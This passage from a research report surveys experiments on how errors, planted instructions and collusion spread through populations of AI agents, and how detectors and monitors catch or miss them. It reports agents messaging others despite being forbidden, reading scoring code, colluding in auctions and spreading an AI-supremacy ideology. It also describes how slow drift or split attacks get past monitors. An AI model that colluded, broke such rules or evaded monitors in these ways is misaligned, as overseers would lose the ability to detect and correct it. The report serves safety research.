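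A map of messages would have no edges between these programs. A co-action network might link them, because their prices move together, but honest competitors' prices also move together when their costs change. Forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would reveal the punishment strategy but not the shared bias, which involves no punishment. To detect the shared bias, an investigator needs an estimate of competitive prices.

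*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. No public record listed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

### What trading programs have that AI agents lack

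Central banks now worry about AI in markets they already monitor closely. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on the same few models could take similar positions and all sell at once. It also warned that trading models might learn to collude, or to cause market stress because it is profitable. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI. They lacked common definitions and comparable data, and struggled to tell how heavily firms depended on a few AI suppliers.

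Regulators can find out who placed an order on an exchange because every order comes from a known account. US traders who deal in 2 million shares or $20 million of shares in a day must also register with the SEC. AI agents have no common system of identifiers. Exchanges and brokers record events in a standard format and have to keep their clocks close to official time, whereas agents' logs come from many companies in different formats. An order to sell 100 shares means the same thing at every broker, but much of what agents' logs contain is ordinary language that somebody has to interpret, such as a message asking another agent to "sort out the access problem".

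Market brakes also depend on a price, a single number that everyone can see and that moves quickly when something goes wrong. The operator of an agent platform would have to choose a substitute, such as the rate of failed tasks or new messages, and decide how large a jump should cause a pause. Someone must also have the power to stop the activity. CME could pause the E-mini because all trading in it took place on CME's own system. A company that runs all its agents on one platform could likewise pause them, and could give them identifiers, a shared clock and a standard log. Nobody has this control over agents that belong to different companies and meet on the open web.

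## Experiments on how errors and coordination spread among AI agents

Researchers who simulate a population of AI agents can choose which agents interact, introduce an error or a minority of agents that won't change position, and rerun the simulation with one thing changed. They don't have this control on the open web. Since 2024, such experiments have used between six and a million agents. The structure of the network often has a large effect on the results, but agents built on different models sometimes respond to the same network in opposite ways.

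### Agreeing on a word

Several of the experiments use the naming game. Two agents meet, each picks a word, and both score points if the words match. Each agent remembers only its recent meetings, and nobody tells the agents to agree as a group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found that language-model agents still settle on a shared word, sometimes with a bias that individual agents don't show. They also added committed agents, which always use a rival word. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a settled word ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model, compared with 25% in an experiment with people, as Passaro, Flint and colleagues note in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026).

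Every agent in Ashery's populations could meet every other. Passaro and colleagues tested this arrangement and three sparser networks, with populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The first sparser network had hubs. With 10,000 agents, the average was 8.6 contacts, but some agents had up to 100. In the second, nearly all agents had four or five contacts, and in the third, all had exactly four. Each population ran on one of four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B or Phi-4) and chose between two words, such as "she" and "he". To make such large populations practical, the researchers replaced live queries with tables of how likely each model was to pick each word after any possible set of five recent meetings. An earlier study had found that these tables closely reproduce the behaviour of live agents.

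For three of the four models, populations agreed fastest when any two agents could meet and slowest when each agent had four contacts. The largest slowdown was about twelvefold, for one word pair with QwQ-32B. With 16 contacts each, no QwQ-32B population took more than 1.8 times as long as when any two agents could meet. Llama didn't follow the pattern, and for three word pairs it agreed fastest with four contacts and slowest when any two agents could meet.

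The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". With 10,000 agents, "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, and "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four contacts.

Llama's choice between "young" and "old" gives the clearest evidence that the network itself can determine the outcome. The population never agreed when everyone could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed contacts. When the researchers kept four contacts per agent but reshuffled them before every meeting, agreement disappeared again. The agents and their number of contacts were the same in both four-contact cases, so the difference must come from meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. A monitor that recorded only how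 many contacts each agent has would not detect this difference.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

Passaro and colleagues also measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a settled word, depending on where those agents sit in the network. Their threshold is the smallest share of committed agents that flipped the population in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median threshold across models and word pairs for populations of 10,000 agents. The edge-end columns are this report's own calculations from the networks' degree distributions.

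| Position of committed agents | Network with hubs: share of agents | Share of edge-ends | Network with similar degrees: share of agents | Share of edge-ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Agents with the fewest contacts | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

On the network with hubs, an attacker who places committed agents at the hubs needs about a sixth as many as one who places them at random. But the share of edge-ends the attacker needs is almost the same wherever the agents are placed. In the main version of the game, each meeting takes place along a randomly chosen edge, so an agent's share of edge-ends is also its share of the places in meetings. The attacker seems to need a roughly fixed share of the conversations, which takes fewer agents when they are at hubs. A monitor worried about this kind of takeover should therefore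 measure a like-minded group's share of all interactions, because its number of members can be misleading.

Results varied widely around these medians. For six word pairs with Llama, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the word that the population favored less. In 27 other cases, at least 95% of the agents had to be committed. In another 15 cases, all with Llama, the population abandoned the settled word without any committed agents.

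Testing a population in which every agent can meet every other can also make it look safer than it is. With Phi-4, overturning the preferred word took 29% of the agents in that setting but only 13% when each agent had four contacts. With Llama, limiting contacts raised the share needed from 24% to 31%. An operator would have to test its own model on its own network to know which effect applies.

### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

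A committed agent only repeats its choice, but in other experiments researchers planted an instruction that told each agent to pass it on. *Agent Smith* (2024) simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that reads images and text. The agents chatted in random pairs, and an attack on one spread exponentially to almost all the others. *Prompt Infection* (2024) showed that instructions could also spread through ordinary text messages between agents.

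Later models vary much more in how easily they pass on such instructions. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues gave one agent in a team of six an ideology to spread while the team worked on a shared coding project. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideologies, such as a love of whales, spread more widely. Adoption was much lower when the first agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent. A brief warning in the agents' instructions almost completely prevented adoption.

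A second experiment tested whether the message would persist through up to ten hand-offs between agents. The researchers wiped the agents' conversation history after each meeting. Many messages changed. One about American dominance turned into a reminder that the agents depended on their computers' operating system. In some chains, the share of agents that passed something on held steady even after the original ideology had faded. A monitor that searched for the original wording would have missed this continued spread.

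*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested how an instruction spreads among personal assistants that never message each other. Each assistant worked for one person, and the assistants were connected only by the files that people exchanged. The researchers simulated three workplaces of 30 assistants each, ran every workplace with each of four models, and planted the instruction in three files at the start.

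| Model | Share of assistants reached | Chance of adoption after reading an affected file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 100% |

The adoption rates come from smaller workplaces of 3 to 12 assistants. Both columns measure the spread of an instruction that the researchers tuned to each model, so they show what a determined attacker might achieve, not how fast an accidental error would spread. The tuning took about 4,000 trials for GPT-5.6 Luna.

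Early in the outbreaks, each affected assistant went on to affect 1.3 to 2.1 others. A reproduction number (R) in that range would normally produce accelerating growth, but the number of affected assistants rose at a roughly constant rate of about one every two time steps, because the problem could spread only when somebody asked an assistant to open an affected file. An analyst who inferred from the steady growth that R was near 1 would have underestimated the problem.

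Transmission was also uneven. More than half of the affected assistants affected nobody else, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files had the most readers in that run, which supports choosing sentinels by how many others act on their output. One file kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 cases in its run. Some chains paused for more than 20 steps before resuming. Resetting an affected assistant doesn't end such an outbreak if the file is still in circulation, so a map of the population needs to include files as nodes, as well as assistants.

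### One contact or several

The assistants usually adopted the planted instruction after reading one affected file, a pattern called simple contagion. Opinions and claims seem to spread differently. To measure this, Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told an agent how many of its contacts had shared a political post and asked whether it would share the post too. They varied the number of contacts from 1 to 155 and repeated each question 200 times, which took about two million queries per post. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small model.

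An agent was usually very unlikely to share a post that few of its contacts had shared, and very likely to share one that all of them had. This resembles Watts's threshold rule, except that the probability rises gradually. But Watts assumed that every agent switches at the same fraction of its contacts, and these agents did not:

| Number of contacts | Share of contacts at which sharing became more likely than not | Equivalent number of contacts |
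|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

A fixed number of contacts doesn't fit either, because the required number rises with degree, though far more slowly than a fixed fraction would imply. If agents with 152 contacts had needed the same fraction as those with 20, they would have waited for 43 to 52 contacts to share.

Among these agents, hubs would be good sentinels even though the contagion is complex. This changes the advice that hubs make poor sentinels under a threshold rule. When a tenth of each agent's contacts have shared a post, an agent with 152 contacts has about an even chance of sharing it, while an agent with 20 contacts will almost certainly refuse.

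The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, the agent shared it 82% of the time. Agents in the same position shared each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. The same model therefore came close to simple contagion for one post but needed reinforcement from more contacts for the others.

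Repeated exposure also adds up. In the simulations, an agent that refused to share decided again each time another contact shared the post. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the chances of sharing at each exposure, the chance that the agent has shared after m exposures is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With a 20% chance at each of three exposures, for example, the total is 49%.

Baumann and Starnini used the measured chances to predict how posts would spread among 1,000 live agents on three networks: two random networks with average degrees of 2 and 5, and one with hubs. The predictions were close, including the share of initial sharers at which a post suddenly reached most of the network. When the researchers averaged the response over all degrees, the predictions failed badly on the network with hubs. They showed posts spreading widely from a tiny number of initial sharers, but 4% to 13% of the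 agents had to share first. It is not surprising that the full method worked, because these agents had no memory and saw only the post and the count. Agents that remember past conversations and read their contacts' arguments would be harder to predict.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, also found a threshold-like response. They told agents running on two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, how many of their ten peers believed a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston. Qwen agents believed a plausible claim only when about three experts or nine unreliable peers supported it. In populations of 30 Qwen agents, beliefs spread to 67% of agents in a clustered network and 43% in a random one with the same average degree, much as Centola had found with people. Once a whole population believed a claim,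 the remaining agents kept believing it after the researchers removed the committed agents that had started it. A monitor would need to catch a false belief early, since removing its source might not be enough.

However, the standard instructions in this experiment told agents that they tend to accept a claim if enough trusted peers accept it, so the threshold was more or less written into the prompt. One peer was enough to persuade an agent described as credulous, while no number of peers could persuade one described as hardened.

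Neither type of contagion fits all of these results. An instruction in a file or message can change an agent's behavior after one reading, while a count of how many others agree tends to do so only when it is large. A monitor could record which kind of contact each edge represents and estimate how agents respond to each kind.

### Coordination without detailed orders

Other experiments test whether agents begin to coordinate without being told how, rather than planting something and tracking its spread. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 10 campaign agents and 40 ordinary users, 20 sympathetic to the campaign and 20 opposed. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In one version they knew only this goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were. In a third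 they met every five rounds to propose strategies, from which a separate agent compiled a shared plan. Each version ran three times for 50 rounds, and agents could choose whom to follow, so the network changed during each run.

The researchers measured coordination within the campaign in three ways:

- **Connections:** the share of possible links that existed, how often an agent's contacts were also linked to each other, and how often links went both ways.
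- **Messages:** how similar the agents' posts were in meaning, and how positive their comments to each other were.
- **Reposts:** how much the agents' choices of what to repost overlapped, measured as in a co-action network.

The experiment also measured the campaign's success by how quickly ordinary users took up the hashtag and how far the campaign's posts travelled. As the agents learned more about their team, coordination rose on all three kinds of measure and the hashtag caught on sooner. Telling agents who their teammates were had nearly as much effect as holding strategy meetings. A monitor that looks for planning sessions could therefore miss a team whose members know only who their teammates are. However, all the campaign agents were told to pursue the same goal, so the experiment doesn't show that agents with separate jobs would begin to cooperate.

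Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* that agents with separate tasks and no shared reward did each other favours outside the intended workflow in 59% of runs on one benchmark and 95% on another.

Two teams have recreated parts of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents organised themselves on a message board. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe one attempt in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. It was part of ROGUE-AI, a project that recreates reported incidents and compares each with a control that lacks only the suspected cause. They ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, each in its own isolated workspace. Half of the agents couldn't finish their task because, according to a note, their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. One line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, but the agents had no instructions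 to use it.

Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it, the first within 62 seconds of the start, and all 35 read other agents' posts. In the control, the same line listed a read-only site instead, and none of the 70 agents posted on the board, although it was still running. Wang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0003 for the difference. This overstates the certainty because the agents could read each other's posts and so weren't independent. The contrast is still striking, but more runs would be better evidence than more agents per run.

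Wang and colleagues also report that 39 of 50 agents without a key posted messages even when forbidden to message other workers. This rate was higher than in the main run, but these runs also included an extra sentence about scoring, so the increase doesn't mean that the rule backfired. The coordination achieved nothing because none of the agents that held keys opened the board.

In an earlier, similar test in September, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026, *OpenAI-HuggingFace*) found that agents rarely asked each other for help. The researchers placed one live agent among simulated ones whose notes appeared in a shared folder, and ran each model 64 times. Requests became much more common when the researchers added a line saying that the agent had been trained to collaborate with others. Models also differed greatly in how much they considered other agents. In a related test, GLM 5.2 did so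 in 2% of runs, while the newer GLM 5.3 did so in 92% and often shared what it had found.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Wang's agents knew that another agent had exactly what they needed and could ask for it on a board. Slocum's agent could only infer from scattered notes that others might have a similar file. Slocum's agents also sometimes realised they were in a test, and a few read the scoring code and asked for help because they thought it would earn points. The researchers excluded runs in which agents had read the code. In both studies, one line of text changed how often agents sought each other out, so operators should record the instructions and configuration files that agents see as well as the messages they send.

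### Larger and mixed populations

Results from small simulations can be wrong for large populations. When GPT-4o agents had four contacts each, they settled on "he" in 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with 100,000. When any two agents could meet, some Llama populations agreed on a word if small but stayed divided permanently above a certain size. In the simulated workplaces of 30 assistants, R fell below 1 only because the outbreak ran out of assistants to affect. An outbreak in a real population of millions of agents would not reach that limit so soon.

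Passaro and colleagues, Baumann and Starnini, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* all used a single model throughout each population. On the open web, agents meet others that run on different models, and even OpenAI's test agents ran on several. Mixing models could slow an outbreak. If R is 2 when every agent runs on a susceptible model, it falls to 0.8 when only a random 40% of agents do, and the outbreak dies out. But companies often use one model for all their agents, and those agents mostly work with each other. R could then stay near 2 inside one company even if the average for the whole population was below 1.

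Under a threshold rule, mixing models could instead make a population easier to tip. A model that switches after a few of its contacts do could supply the early adopters needed to switch a model with a higher threshold. Results from either model alone would not reveal this effect. Baumann and Starnini say that predicting a mixed population would require measuring each model's response separately. If agents also trust some models more than others, researchers would need to measure every pairing of sender and receiver, so five models would require 25 sets of measurements instead of five.

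## Experiments that test detectors on AI agent populations

Researchers have also built and tested detectors for groups of AI agents. Some detectors track how a population behaves over time, some analyse the network of messages between agents, and others examine the models' internals. In most tests, the researchers planted the harmful agents themselves, and few compared their detector with a simple monitor that checks each agent separately.

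Many of the papers report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. This is the same measure as the AUC in the Twitter tests, and guessing scores 0.5. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms. If every harmful case scored higher than 99% of harmless cases but lower than the other 1%, the AUROC would be 0.99, but catching any harmful case would mean also flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

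### Behaviour over time

Factories use control charts to notice when a machine starts to go wrong. An inspector regularly measures something, such as the width of a bolt, and investigates if a measurement falls outside its usual range. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted this method to AI agents:

1. Ask every agent the same questions at regular intervals, and convert the answers into lists of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers.
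2. Measure how much each agent's answers differ from the other agents' answers and from its own earlier ones.
3. Use these differences to place the whole population at one point on a line for each time step. The point moves when the population's answers change.
4. Raise an alarm if the point is more than k standard deviations from its average over a reference period.

If the average is 10, the standard deviation is 0.5 and k is 3, the alarm goes off below 8.5 or above 11.5. When measurements are independent and follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them fall outside this range by chance. An operator who checked once a minute would get about four false alarms a day.

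Helm and colleagues tested two choices of reference period on five agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents answered 50 questions, 10 of which had correct answers that changed over time, and learned new answers by asking one another. With a fixed reference period, the chart raised repeated false alarms because the agents kept learning. With a reference period that always covered the latest 200 steps, the usual range shifted as the agents learned, and the false alarms mostly stopped.

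A moving range can also follow harmful change. In another test, one planted agent began replying with a set phrase instead of the right answer. The chart clearly detected a sudden switch but mostly missed a gradual one, which also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy. Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a slow enough change can get past any chart with a moving range, but can shift the population only by a limited amount. They conjecture that any monitor that tolerates legitimate learning will miss harm that arrives slowly enough.

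A monitor might partly avoid the trade-off by keeping a fixed range for questions whose correct answers never change, because agents that already know those answers have no good reason to change them. This wouldn't help against harm confined to subjects where the facts change.

The same paper includes simulations of up to 100,000 agents, with simple rules for storing and repeating answers in place of the language model. The monitor questioned a panel of 100 agents. In one setting, 100 planted agents among 100,000 got their phrase into the memory of 57% of the others, while the chart raised fewer alarms than in matched runs without planted agents. In a setting with fewer questions, a single planted agent reached every other agent. Alarms then became 1.4 to 1.8 times as common in populations of 1,000 or more, but an operator could easily miss that increase without a clean copy of the population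 for comparison.

The chart also doesn't identify which agent caused a change, and using it requires permission to question the agents, which someone watching a public website wouldn't have. The researchers calculated each population's path after the run had ended, using later measurements as well as earlier ones, so they have not shown how well the method works during a run.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for coordination in the behaviour over time of groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent chose a number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all adjusted in the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so they had to take on different roles to win.

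The main test uses mutual information (I), which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

S = I(group's error now; group's error next round) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; group's error next round)

S is positive if the group as a whole predicts its own future better than its members' separate contributions do. For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome depends only on whether they chose the same number. Neither choice alone gives any information about the outcome, but the two choices together determine it. Riedl compared S with its value in shuffled data. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests of this kind for claims that a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts.

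Across 600 groups, the combined evidence for coordination was very strong (p < 10⁻¹⁶). But only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, which is fewer than the 5% expected with no coordination. The test is therefore useful for studying many similar groups, but an operator couldn't use it to decide which group to investigate. It also can't distinguish harmful coordination from useful coordination, which this game rewarded.

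### Message graphs

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a graph neural network to find agents that an attacker has compromised. For each agent, the network starts with a list of numbers that summarises what the agent has written. It repeatedly updates this list using the lists of the agents that send it messages, so the agent's final score reflects both the agent and its neighbours. If the score is high, G-Safeguard cuts the agent's outgoing connections.

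The researchers trained G-Safeguard on conversations among eight agents, with the attackers labelled, and then used it on larger groups without retraining. The table shows the share of agents that behaved wrongly or harmfully after three rounds of messages:

| Number of agents | Without G-Safeguard | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 50.8% | 11.5% |
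| 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |

In smaller groups, G-Safeguard's accuracy at recognising attackers was mostly above 75%, but this figure doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms. When attacks came through the tools of agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it on all four types of network. In a chain of agents, for example, the share that misbehaved rose from 21% to 29%. All the models tested date from 2024, so the results may differ for current models.

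An operator may not have labelled examples of attacks, so *BlindGuard* (2025) looks for unusual agents instead of known attacks. According to *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), such detectors may compress the map and flag agents that they can't reconstruct well, learn from artificially created abnormal agents, or flag agents that differ from their neighbours. A detector that compares neighbours could miss a tight group in which every member is compromised. *SAIGuard* (2026) compares its own method with six earlier detectors, including BlindGuard.

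*SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) maps the steps of a task instead of the agents. Each plan, tool call or message is a node, and the edges show the order of steps, who delegated work to whom, and where data went. SKYNET learns only from normal runs, which it sorts into 150 typical patterns. It flags any new run that is far from every pattern, with a cut-off chosen to flag fewer than 1% of normal runs.

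SKYNET caught 89.4% of 808 faulty or attacked runs and wrongly flagged 0.89% of normal ones. GuardAgent, a monitor that reads individual agents' text, caught 11.1% with the same false alarm rate. GuardAgent caught none of the 200 runs that failed through ordinary mistakes. Even without those runs, SKYNET caught about 86% and GuardAgent about 15%.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a network-level detector can outperform a per-agent one, but it has a serious weakness. The normal runs came from one public dataset and the abnormal runs from three others, so SKYNET may partly have learned to recognise the source of a run. That could also explain why it caught all 200 ordinary failures, even subtle ones. If only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, about ten in eleven alarms would be false. SKYNET also examines one task at a time, so it could miss a scheme spread over many tasks.

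Other researchers have mapped agents' interactions in detail without building a detector. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs by coding teams of 1 to 16 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their maps include agents and files as nodes and record the time and direction of every message, read and write, but they miss files that agents open through a command line.

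The results show that normal traffic would be hard to define. Teams piecing together a shared specification formed dense networks, while teams working through a chain of steps formed sparse ones. Naming one agent as coordinator didn't make it a hub. When Destefanis and Aste collected data on the specification task twice, with identical prompts and the same model, the number of messages grew with team size at very different rates in the two sets of data.

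In eight-agent teams where only four agents held part of the specification, the other four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask for everything. A monitor that flagged agents for sending many messages would have flagged the ones with the least work. A useful alarm would probably need a separate baseline for each type of task, built from many runs.

Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, use a simpler record called a traffic matrix, a table with a row for each sender and a column for each recipient. Each cell counts delivered and failed messages separately, so blocked attempts are also recorded. A second table counts every hop when agents relay messages for each other.

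The researchers demonstrated the tables on a small simulation in which a central agent sent others to explore a map. If all messages should go to or from the central agent, a count anywhere else in the table is easy to spot. The method needs neither the contents of messages nor access to the models. But the researchers planted no misbehaviour, so the simulation provides no error rates for the method as a detector.

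### Signals inside the models

Agents may collude without showing it in their messages, so several teams have looked for evidence in hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it works. This requires access to the model itself, which operators have when they run an open-weight model but usually not when they use another company's model over the internet.

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, developed a spectral method for finding coalitions. They estimate the mutual information between each pair of agents' hidden states and use it as the weight of the edge between them. They then look for the division into groups A and B with the lowest value of

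cut/vol(A) + cut/vol(B)

Here cut is the total weight of the edges between the groups, and vol(A) adds up the edge weights of each agent in A. Suppose agents 1 and 2 share an edge of weight 0.8, as do agents 3 and 4, and every other pair shares an edge of weight 0.1. Separating 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 gives 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4, while separating 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 gives 1.8. The method approximates the best division using an eigenvector calculated from the edge weights.

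The main test used 12 small neural networks, which the researchers trained to coordinate in three groups of four, each containing two pairs. The spectral method separated one group cleanly from the other two in four of five runs. Applying it again within each part recovered all six pairs every time. For comparison, the researchers trained another 12 networks separately, so that those in the same group gave the same answers without interacting. Clustering these networks by behaviour found three groups, while the spectral method correctly found no coalitions.

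However, all the networks in a coordinated group received the same signal about their group's target, which would have made their hidden states related even without coordination. The separately trained networks received independent random inputs, and when Berg and colleagues gave them shared inputs, the method found false groups. The method may therefore be detecting shared inputs, which agents on the same project would have for innocent reasons. A further test used a single small language model instead of separate agents. The model was given sentences about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and the method recovered the teams that the sentences described.

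In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect collusion. Probes are small classifiers trained to recognise patterns in a model's hidden states. They trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents were told to collude, then combined the scores of all the agents in a group. They tested the probes on blackjack games in which players secretly signalled information about the cards. The best method for each of four open-weight models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts, caught only 11 of 20 cases even after seeing examples from the probes' training data.

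The probes transferred only partly to agents that had begun colluding without instructions. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* suggests an explanation. In its tests, the same type of probe couldn't tell real colluders from agents that had refused an instruction to collude (AUROC 0.46), because it had mostly learned to detect the instruction rather than the decision to follow it.

The paper also shows how timing can inflate results. Checking for votes for the colluders' option gives an AUROC of 0.990 after a committee has voted, but finds nothing before the vote, when an alarm could still prevent harm. Reading the discussion before the vote helps little, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had argued for that option in public. The best transcript reader caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate.

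A probe trained on agents that had freely chosen whether to collude did better, catching 45% of attempts at the same false alarm rate. With the instruction removed from the text, its AUROC for telling colluders from refusers was 0.73. Hidden states seem to contain some information about an agent's decision, but not yet enough for a reliable alarm. Probes also detected, with an AUROC of 0.995, agents whose goal of colluding came from training instead of instructions, though they may have detected other traces of that training.

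Agents can also pass hidden states directly to each other, which is faster than writing text but leaves nothing for a transcript monitor to read. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, built a monitor for these messages and tested it in a simulated auction where a cartel tried to keep bids low. It checks, in order, whether:

- the message is unusual compared with normal ones
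- the recipient's bids change compared with a matched run in which the researchers blocked or replaced the message
- the message contains features that are rare or absent in normal messages

The mean AUROC was 0.993 when both agents ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different models. For both figures, the harmful cases include collusion in ordinary text. In markets of 25 to 100 bidders that all ran on the same small model, the AUROC was at least 0.917.

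These figures probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice. In all of these markets, the comparison with a matched run alone gave a perfect score, while the check for unusual messages scored between 0.5 and 0.67. An operator would therefore need a matched run for every suspicious message.

The market tests also covered only pairs of cartel members, with and without the secret message. They never checked whether the monitor would wrongly flag honest bidders, so it didn't have to find a cartel among 100 bidders. The lowest score, 0.917, came from only eight decisions. Kaur and colleagues told recipients to expect a private signal and work out its intent, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would develop such a code by themselves.

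### What each detector needs and how it was tested

| Detector | Needs access to model internals? | What the researchers planted | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control charts, Helm and colleagues | No, but must question the agents | Agents that start giving false answers | Fixed and moving reference periods |
| Coordination test, Riedl | No | Nothing | Shuffled data |
| G-Safeguard, Wang and colleagues | No, but reads messages | Attackers | No defence |
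| SKYNET, Zhang and colleagues | No, but needs a record of every step | Nothing; used existing sets of failures and attacks | A per-agent text monitor and other graph detectors |
| Spectral method, Berg and colleagues | Yes | Groups with shared rewards | Clustering by behaviour |
| Group probes, Rose and colleagues | Yes | Agents told to collude | Language models reading transcripts |
| Hidden-state monitor, Kaur and colleagues | Yes | A bidding cartel | Each check used alone |

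The largest groups of language-model agents in these tests had 80 to 100 members. The simulation of 100,000 agents used simple rules instead of a language model. Only SKYNET's test included a monitor that checks each agent separately. Transcript readers are a related comparison, but they read the whole group's conversation, which a per-agent monitor would not see.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* cites an experiment in which Makins and colleagues split an attack among several copies of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked each copy separately, unless the defender knew which copies were working together. A map of the network may therefore be most useful for choosing which agents' records an ordinary monitor should check together.

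## Measurements of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook is a public website that works like Reddit, except that its members are meant to be AI agents. They write posts in topic-based communities, comment on one another's posts and vote. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that prompts them to check the site every few hours. Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Anyone can download its posts and comments, so more than a dozen studies of it had appeared by the end of March.

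*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed Moltbook until 6 October and found that the number of agents posting or commenting each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. By October the site had about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few tens of agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time. About 185,000 of the more than 1.5 million registered agents had ever posted or commented. The security firm Wiz found that roughly 17,000 people controlled those 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each.

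### Why the network studies disagree

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports the earliest detailed measurements, covering 6,159 active agents over the first three and a half days. Half of the posts that received a comment got one within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of all messages, and seven templates accounted for 16.1%.

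Holtz drew an edge from each agent to every agent it had replied to. Reciprocity, the share of edges with a matching edge in the other direction, was 0.197, compared with 30% to 70% in some human networks. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found a reciprocity of only 1.09% in data up to 10 February. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, built a third network from about as many posts as Li, but with over three times as many comments:

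| Study | Posts | Comments | Agents in the network | Edges | Do replies to comments create edges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 13,875 | 115,031 | 5,981 | 70,145 | Yes |
| Li | 226,938 | 447,043 | 22,620 | 68,207 | No |
| Sodano and colleagues | 235,572 | 1,540,238 | 39,924 | about 576,000 | No |

The different ways of counting edges, shown in the last column, could explain most of the gap in reciprocity. If agent A comments on B's post and B replies to that comment, Holtz counts an edge in each direction, while Li counts only A's comment, because only that comment addresses a post's author. Holtz's network has 6,899 pairs of agents with edges both ways, and the same data contains roughly 8,000 replies to comments, so nearly all of the mutual pairs could be authors replying to comments on their own posts.

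Sampling also affects these measurements. Li collected only 11.6% of the comments made in the period, and 39% of those had no author name. Missing comments lower measured reciprocity, because two agents who replied to each other look like a one-way pair if the sample lacks either agent's replies.

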